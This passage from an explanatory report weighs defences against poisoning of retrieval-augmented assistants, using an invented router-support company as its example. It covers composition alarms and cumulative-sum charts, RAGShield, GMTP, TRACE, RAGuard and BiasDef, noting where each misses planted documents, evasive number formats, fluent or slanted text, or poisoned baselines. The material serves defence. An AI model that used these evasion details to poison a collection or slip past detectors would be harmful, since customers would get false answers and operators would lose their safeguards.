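where B is the largest change in any one token's vector. For a two-token number in a 200-token passage, the limit is 1% of B. But the proof assumes that the other tokens' vectors stay the same. In modern embedding models each token's vector depends on the words around it, so the limit isn't strict. The measurements are more convincing. Patil altered numbers in government-style passages to make 174 pairs and tested two embedding models, and a detection threshold of 0.05 caught none of the changes with either model.

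The revised RAGShield extracts each dollar amount or percentage, works out what it refers to, and compares it with the figures other documents give for the same thing. Patil tested it on 2,742 passages from five publications from the IRS, the US tax authority, with 430 altered figures. RAGShield caught all of them, while a detector based on embeddings missed 81.6%.

All 430 attacks changed figures that appeared in at least two passages. Only 86 of the 199 distinct figures in the collection met that condition, so the test didn't cover the other 113. It also wouldn't cover the partner's voltage if no other document mentioned it. RAGShield flagged none of 100 harmless passages, but this false positive test was very easy because the passages came from a general question-answering dataset and contained no government figures to check. The paper doesn't report how often RAGShield flags legitimate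 tax guidance, which may give different amounts for different years or types of taxpayer.

In a separate test, 43 of 139 attempts to evade the check succeeded, all because the extractor didn't recognise how the number was written. Patil argues that a language model would also be less likely to repeat a number in an unusual format, but doesn't measure how often that happens.

RAGShield also uses a calendar of expected changes. The IRS announces new amounts in October or November, so a change in April is suspicious even if no other document contradicts it. On its own, the calendar caught 22 of 100 attacks in a smaller test. The invented company could apply the same idea more strictly, because the voltage of a router already on sale should almost never change. It could hold any edit to that figure until an engineer approves it.

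Patil also tested RAGShield with false reference figures. With three sources per figure, it caught 83.3% of attacks when all three sources were correct, 87.5% when two were poisoned and 45.8% when all three were poisoned. Patil explains that the rate was higher with two poisoned sources because the system was reacting to disagreement between the sources, and that the figure it flagged might be the correct one.

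## When a composition alarm misses poisoning or fires without it

A composition alarm needs little more than a source label on each document. It costs less to run than signatures or a comparison of old and new text, so a company might be tempted to rely on it alone. That would be reasonable if five premises held:

1. Poisoning changes the count or share of a category that the company tracks.
2. The change is larger than the ordinary churn in that category.
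3. The baseline contains no poison.
4. Staff can tell from the alarm whether they are dealing with an attack or a routine change.
5. The alarm goes off before a search or a training run uses the poisoned data.

The sudden upload of 2,000 partner files comes close to meeting all five. Smaller and slower attacks don't.

### Poisoning that changes no tracked category

Editing a document in place leaves it in its old category, and a repointed connector can keep its old label. The company could respond by tracking more, for example by counting edits as their own category. Suppose staff and partners make an average of 200 honest edits a week. If the edits are independent and happen at a steady average rate, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average, here about 14. One malicious edit then raises the count by only 0.07 standard deviations,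 too little to notice. Comparing the old and new text can find that edit.

The company cares most about the share of documents that are false, but it can't track that share either, because it doesn't know which documents are false and would delete them if it did.

### Injections smaller than the churn

Partner uploads average 50 a week. If they vary as a Poisson count, the standard deviation is about 7. *XCHART Statement*, part of the manual for the SAS statistics package, gives three standard deviations as the common limit on an ordinary control chart. That puts the limit just above 71, so the alarm goes off at 72 uploads. In an average week, it takes 22 extra files to set it off. Zou and colleagues planted five files for each question, which is only 0.7 standard deviations.

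| What the company counts | Normal week | Standard deviation | Extra documents needed to reach the limit | Five extra documents, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All additions | 1,000 | 31.6 | 95 | 0.2 |
| Resolved tickets | 550 | 23.5 | 71 | 0.2 |
| Partner uploads | 50 | 7.1 | 22 | 0.7 |
| Uploads from one of ten partner accounts | 5 | 2.2 | 7 | 2.2 |

Even 22 extra files trigger the alarm only about half the time, because the number of honest uploads may be below average that week. An attack would have to add about 33 files to have a 95% chance of triggering it.

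The weekly partner limit would produce a false alarm about once in 500 weeks, but only if uploads are independent. Partners often upload several files together. If they always uploaded in batches of four, the average would still be 50, but the standard deviation would double to 14. The same limit would then produce a false alarm about one week in 12, and a new limit set at three standard deviations would take 43 extra files to trigger.

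Finer categories make small additions easier to detect. If the company counts each partner account separately, seven extra files from one account are enough to trigger the alarm, instead of 22. But any of the ten counts can now exceed its limit by chance, which would cause a false alarm about once every 19 weeks. Lowering the limits to catch five extra files would cause a false alarm in more than one week in four.

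Counting by topic may be more useful against an attack on a single question, because the planted documents must be about that question's subject. Suppose the company sorts its 1,000 weekly additions into 500 narrow topics, averaging two documents each, and sets an alarm to go off when any topic gets seven or more in a week. Five planted tickets would trigger it about 59% of the time. Chance alone would cause slightly more than two false alarms a week, and a reviewer could read all the documents in well under an hour. Real tickets would cause more false alarms, since a single outage can fill one topic with dozens of them. The method would also miss an attack that needs only one document.

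### Slow additions and the cumulative-sum chart

A slow attack is easier to find with a chart of the cumulative-sum score described earlier. The chart uses the same settings, an allowance of 4 above the usual 50 uploads a week and an alarm when the score exceeds 35.

In the example below, someone adds ten extra partner files every week from week 3.

| Week | Honest uploads | Extra files | Total | Score |
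|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 0 | 47 | 0 |
| 2 | 56 | 0 | 56 | 2 |
| 3 | 51 | 10 | 61 | 9 |
| 4 | 44 | 10 | 54 | 9 |
| 5 | 58 | 10 | 68 | 23 |
| 6 | 49 | 10 | 59 | 28 |
| 7 | 46 | 10 | 56 | 30 |
| 8 | 55 | 10 | 65 | 41 |

No week reaches the ordinary limit of 72, but the score passes 35 in week 8. By then, the collection holds 60 of the extra files.

The allowance determines which attacks the chart detects fastest. *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, recommends an allowance of half the shift the chart should detect, so an allowance of 4 suits an attack of about eight files a week. A higher alarm level means fewer false alarms but slower detection. The settings here are close to a common choice of half a standard deviation for the allowance and five standard deviations for the alarm level. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an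 online textbook, gives an average of 465 observations between false alarms for that common choice, or about nine years of weekly counts.

The chart is much better than a weekly limit at finding small, steady additions. SAS recommends cumulative sums for shifts of between 0.5 and 2 standard deviations, and cites a 1976 finding that a chart designed for a shift of one standard deviation detects it about four times as fast as an ordinary chart. The chart would take six or seven weeks on average to detect ten extra files a week, compared with about 18 for the weekly limit. It would take about 22 weeks to detect five extra files a week, compared with more than a year for the weekly limit.

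That is still a long time to leave poisoned documents in a collection. An attack that adds five files once and then stops would probably never trigger the alarm, because the score drifts back towards zero in ordinary weeks. False alarms become much more common when uploads arrive in batches. With batches of four, this chart would produce a false alarm about every 30 weeks.

### A baseline that already contains poison

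Suppose an attacker was already adding 20 malicious partner files a week when the company measured its baseline. The company would take 70 uploads a week as normal, with a standard deviation of about 8.4, and the alarm would go off at 96 instead of 72. Those 20 files would be counted as normal uploads, and the attacker could add another 25 in an average week without setting off the alarm.

The chart might then go off when the attack ends. StatTools' *CUSUM and Shewhart Charts for Poisson Distributed Counts Explained* notes that a monitor can plot one sum for increases and another for decreases. If uploads fell back to 50, the sum for decreases would grow by about 16 a week and set off an alarm in the third week. Staff who assumed that only increases matter would probably ignore that alarm.

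Patil's tests of RAGShield showed a similar weakness in checks that assume the existing collection is correct. CleanBase avoids this weakness because it needs no baseline, but it produces many false flags. The company could run a check like CleanBase once before measuring the baseline, and again whenever it starts a new baseline.

### Routine changes that look like attacks

Suppose the company retires an old wiki and moves 3,000 of its pages into the current one within a week. The table compares that week's additions with those from a normal week and from the week when 2,000 extra partner files arrived.

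| Source | Normal week | 2,000 extra partner files | 3,000 migrated wiki pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual pages | 30% | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| Resolved tickets | 55% | 18.3% | 13.8% |
| Staff wiki | 10% | 3.3% | 77.5% |
| Partner uploads | 5% | 68.3% | 1.3% |
| PSI | 0 | 2.35 | 2.32 |

PSI is almost the same for the migration as for the attack, so no threshold can separate them. The shares show which source grew, but not why. A partner might upload 2,000 files because it has launched a product line, and someone with a stolen staff password might add 3,000 wiki pages.

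Most alarms of this size will be false if harmless changes trigger them more often than attacks do. For example, if migrations and product launches trigger the alarm four times a year and a bulk attack triggers it once every five years, only one alarm in 21 comes from an attack. After dismissing 20 false alarms, staff may not look closely at the next one.

Knowing whether a writer is new can help the company decide how soon to investigate. If all 2,000 partner files came from an account that had never uploaded anything, the company should investigate sooner than if they came from an established one. Checking for new writers produces few alerts for partners, who rarely open new accounts, but is much less useful for tickets. If 200 of the 550 weekly tickets come from customers writing for the first time, an alert for each would produce 200 a week, nearly all of them false. A migration may also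 cause a false alert if it runs under a newly created role, and the check would miss an attacker using a stolen older account.

The company can handle planned changes better by recording the expected result beforehand. The migration team could list the 3,000 page identifiers and the role that will write them, and a program could compare the list with what arrived. If 3,005 pages appeared, the program would identify the five extra ones, which no measure of composition could find among so many. Preparing the list takes some work, and an unplanned but legitimate change would still set off the alarm.

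The list wouldn't help if five of the 3,000 pages were already false in the old wiki. Once staff knew that the migration had caused the alarm, they would probably close the case. Even a reviewer who read 100 of the pages at random would have only about a 16% chance of seeing at least one false page. To have a 95% chance, the reviewer would need to read about 1,350 pages.

### Alarms that come too late

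Suppose customers ask the targeted question 20 times a week, and five planted tickets arrive at a random point in the week. A weekly check runs half a week later on average, after about ten customers have received the wrong answer. Pathak's bound on exposed queries supports a similar conclusion about checks that learn from customers' questions.

A daily check would shorten the wait, and ten extra partner files in a day would be enough to reach a limit of three standard deviations. But the company would run five tests a week instead of one, which would produce about one false alarm a year instead of one in nearly ten years.

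The surest way to get an alarm in time is to hold new documents until someone has checked them. At a minute per document, checking all 1,000 weekly additions would take about 17 hours. Holding only wiki pages and partner uploads would reduce this to two and a half hours but leave out the tickets, which any customer can write. Holding the tickets too would delay the ones customers need most. When a firmware update breaks a router, support agents would have to answer the same question by hand until a reviewer released the first useful tickets.

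A hold without a reviewer works only if it lasts longer than the alarm takes to go off. In the cumulative-sum example, a one-week hold would have released 50 of the 60 extra files before the alarm went off. A six-week hold would have kept all 60 out of the collection, but it would also have delayed every legitimate installation guide by six weeks.

Training can tolerate such a delay more easily. If the monthly export left out tickets less than six weeks old, the fine-tuned model would learn about new faults six weeks later, but the support assistant could still find those tickets through search. The delay would give agents time to notice a false ticket before it affects the weights, whereas a composition alarm might not fire on five false tickets. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage. Even a successful attack may therefore change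 the composition very little, which is another reason to hold back training data.

### Checking documents after the search

Another approach is to examine the few documents that a search has just returned. This check works the same way whether a document arrived in a burst, arrived years ago, or was edited in place, so it covers some cases that a composition alarm misses. It doesn't protect training jobs, and as Jin and colleagues point out, it has to run for every user question.

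Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, describe a filter for documents with unnatural wording. Some attackers insert words that make little sense to a reader but bring the document's embedding closer to the target question. GMTP looks for them in four steps:

1. For each retrieved document, calculate how strongly each token affects the similarity between the document and the question, and select up to ten of the most influential tokens.
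2. Hide each selected token in turn and have a small language model, BERT, estimate the probability of the original token from the surrounding text.
3. Average the five lowest probabilities.
4. Remove the document if this average is below a tenth of the usual value for relevant documents from the same field.

In the main tests, the average was below 1% for poisoned documents and about 14–34% for other documents. GMTP removed at least 96% of the poisoned documents that the two main embedding models had retrieved, across three attacks and three datasets. For the version of PoisonedRAG that adapts its wording to the search model, the attack success rate fell from 70–90% to below 10%.

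Kim and colleagues report that GMTP wrongly removed at most about 5% of harmless documents. With ten documents per search, a 5% rate means one wrong removal for every two questions. Search quality fell proportionally more. With the Contriever embedding model and no attack, nDCG@10 dropped from 0.488 to 0.452 on Natural Questions, from 0.604 to 0.519 on HotpotQA and from 0.515 to 0.386 on MS-MARCO. One likely reason is that relevant documents can contain rare but important words, which BERT also predicts poorly. Support tickets contain many model numbers and error codes, so the invented company would have to measure this loss on its own questions.

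GMTP was about 20% faster on average than a perplexity filter and nearly 80% faster than defences that do extra work while the model writes its answer. It needs access to the embedding model's internal calculations, which a company that rents its model through an online service may not have. Its main weakness is that it looks for unnatural wording rather than falsehood. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss false information or biased news articles written in ordinary language, and they didn't test it on them. They argue that such documents are less certain to appear in search results. But the fluently worded version of PoisonedRAG still filled most of the top five search results in Zou and colleagues' experiments.

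### Looking for agreement among the retrieved documents

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, which can detect fluent poisoned text because it looks for several documents that promote the same answer. It first measures which tokens in each retrieved document most increase the language model's probability of writing "Yes, the answer is:". It ignores punctuation, very common words and words from the question, and keeps phrases that appear in several documents. For each phrase, it measures which tokens most increase the probability of writing that phrase. If the same tokens recur across documents, it raises an alert and lists them, which often reveals the attacker's answer.

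Chen and colleagues tested TRACE with PoisonedRAG. The table gives results for one balanced setting, averaged over several models and three datasets.

| Documents retrieved | Poisoned among them, in an attack | Attacks detected | False alarms when none are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 88.1% | 13.2% |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% | 58.3% |
| 20 | 5 | 99.4% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 3 | 23.0% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 1 | 10.0% | 13.2% |

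The last row shows that TRACE, at this setting, was no more likely to raise an alert when one of the five documents was poisoned than when none were. A looser setting raised an alert for 68.4% of those attacks, but it identified part of the attacker's answer in only 7.6%. Something other than the poison therefore probably triggered most of the extra alerts.

False alarms rise with the number of retrieved documents because each document adds another chance for the same words to recur. Chen and colleagues advise operators to adjust the settings for the number of documents they retrieve.

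Suppose the invented company runs TRACE on 10,000 questions a week, and five planted tickets fill the search results for 20 of them. TRACE would flag about 18 of those 20, along with about 1,300 harmless searches, so roughly one alert in 75 would be correct. A stricter setting reduces the false alarm rate to 7.7%, which is still about 770 false alerts a week. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE only as a first screening step whose alerts need further checks.

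TRACE also raises alerts when genuine passages agree. The researchers tested it with three models on 17 searches in which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, and it raised an alert in 39% of the tests. The sample is small, but the problem would matter in a support collection, where several tickets with the same fix are usually a sign that the fix works.

At the balanced setting, TRACE took an average of 3.8 seconds per question with five documents, 10 seconds with ten and 50 seconds with twenty. If the check ran before every answer, customers would notice even a 3.8-second delay. The company could run it afterwards, but then it would only reveal that a customer may have already received a bad answer. TRACE also requires access to the language model's internal calculations, which commercial assistants don't normally offer.

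*RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach and looks for one document that changes the answer by itself. The system writes an answer from all the retrieved documents, then writes it again with each document left out in turn. It discards the document whose removal changes the answer most, giving extra weight to removals that make the model more certain. With five documents, this takes six answers instead of one, although an operator that runs its own model can produce most of them in parallel.

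In their tests on Natural Questions, no attack succeeded against this check. This is limited evidence that the check works, because the attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time even with no defence, and each condition had only 33 to 190 questions. Zero successes in 33 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%. The researchers also wrote the poisoned documents themselves and have not yet tested the method on PoisonedRAG.

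Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the check can fail when several poisoned documents agree, because the others still support the same answer after one is removed. TRACE is designed for that case, so the two methods might complement each other, though running both would combine their overhead and false alarms. RAGuard also has trouble with a harmless document that contains a unique fact. If only one manual page gives the router's voltage, removing it changes the answer, and the system may discard the page the customer needs.

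Attackers who know how a detector works can also adapt to it. In several studies, including Jin and colleagues' tests of CleanBase, adapting made the poison harder to find but also weakened the attack.

### Accurate documents that favour one side

All of these methods assume that a poisoned document contains a falsehood, unnatural wording or an instruction. Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Bias Injection Attacks on RAG Databases and Sanitization Defenses*, studied documents that are factually correct but support only one side of an open question. The results below come from their later revision of the paper, titled *Epistemic Bias Injection*.

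At the invented company, a customer might ask whether to replace an older router. A partner that sells the replacement could upload ten accurate files about the new router's advantages and none about its drawbacks. Ten files are only 1.4 standard deviations above a normal week, and a reviewer who checked every sentence would find no errors.

Wu and Saxena measure slant with a polarization score. They take a few passages with different opinions on one question, convert them to embeddings, and find the direction in which the embeddings differ most. Because the topic is the same in all the passages, they expect this direction to reflect opinion. With u as a vector of length 1 in that direction and E(d) as the embedding of document d,

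polarization score = u · E(d)

The product gives the document's position on the line between the two sides. For 350 passages on 50 questions, the scores had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with GPT-5.2's ratings of how strongly each passage supported or opposed the proposition.

The main experiment used 452 controversial questions and a collection of 4,662 Wikipedia pages. The researchers added one, five or ten slanted passages for each question, then retrieved the top five passages. Without a defence, searches lost between 15% and 98% of the relevant passages they had previously found, depending on the number of slanted passages added. The answers from all three language models tested shifted towards the slanted passages, even though the prompt told the models to think critically about what they read.

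An automated fact-checker couldn't check about 70% of the sentences in both the slanted and the ordinary passages. Of the rest, it supported 73% to 79% in the slanted passages and 63% in the ordinary ones, so a filter based on its verdicts would have favoured the attacker's passages.

Wu and Saxena propose a filter called BiasDef. For each question, it takes 20 candidate passages and looks for the similarity cutoff at which the polarization scores of the passages above and below it differ most. It discards the passages above the cutoff and returns the best five of the rest. This method assumes that an attacker's passages resemble the question more closely than ordinary ones do. In the main experiment, BiasDef reduced the shift in answers by a factor of about six compared with no defence. For more than 70% of questions, no slanted passage remained in the top five.

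The researchers measured that shift with the same kind of score that the filter uses, so the filter may look better than it would to human readers. The count of slanted passages is a more independent measure, and by that measure the defence is incomplete. When the researchers added ten passages per question, slanted ones still made up about 20% of the top five.

BiasDef adds 465 milliseconds per question. When there is no attack, it also lowers the share of relevant passages found from 64% to 56%, because it sometimes discards good passages for matching the question too well. These drawbacks would outweigh the benefit for questions about a router's voltage, which have one correct answer and leave little room for slant. The company could use the filter only for questions about which product to buy.

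Wu and Saxena define bias as a shift from what searches returned before the attacker added to the collection, so they don't have to decide which opinion is neutral. But an honest partner's enthusiastic product guide can cause the same shift. The company would still have to decide how many promotional files one partner may contribute, and whether the assistant should tell customers who wrote them.
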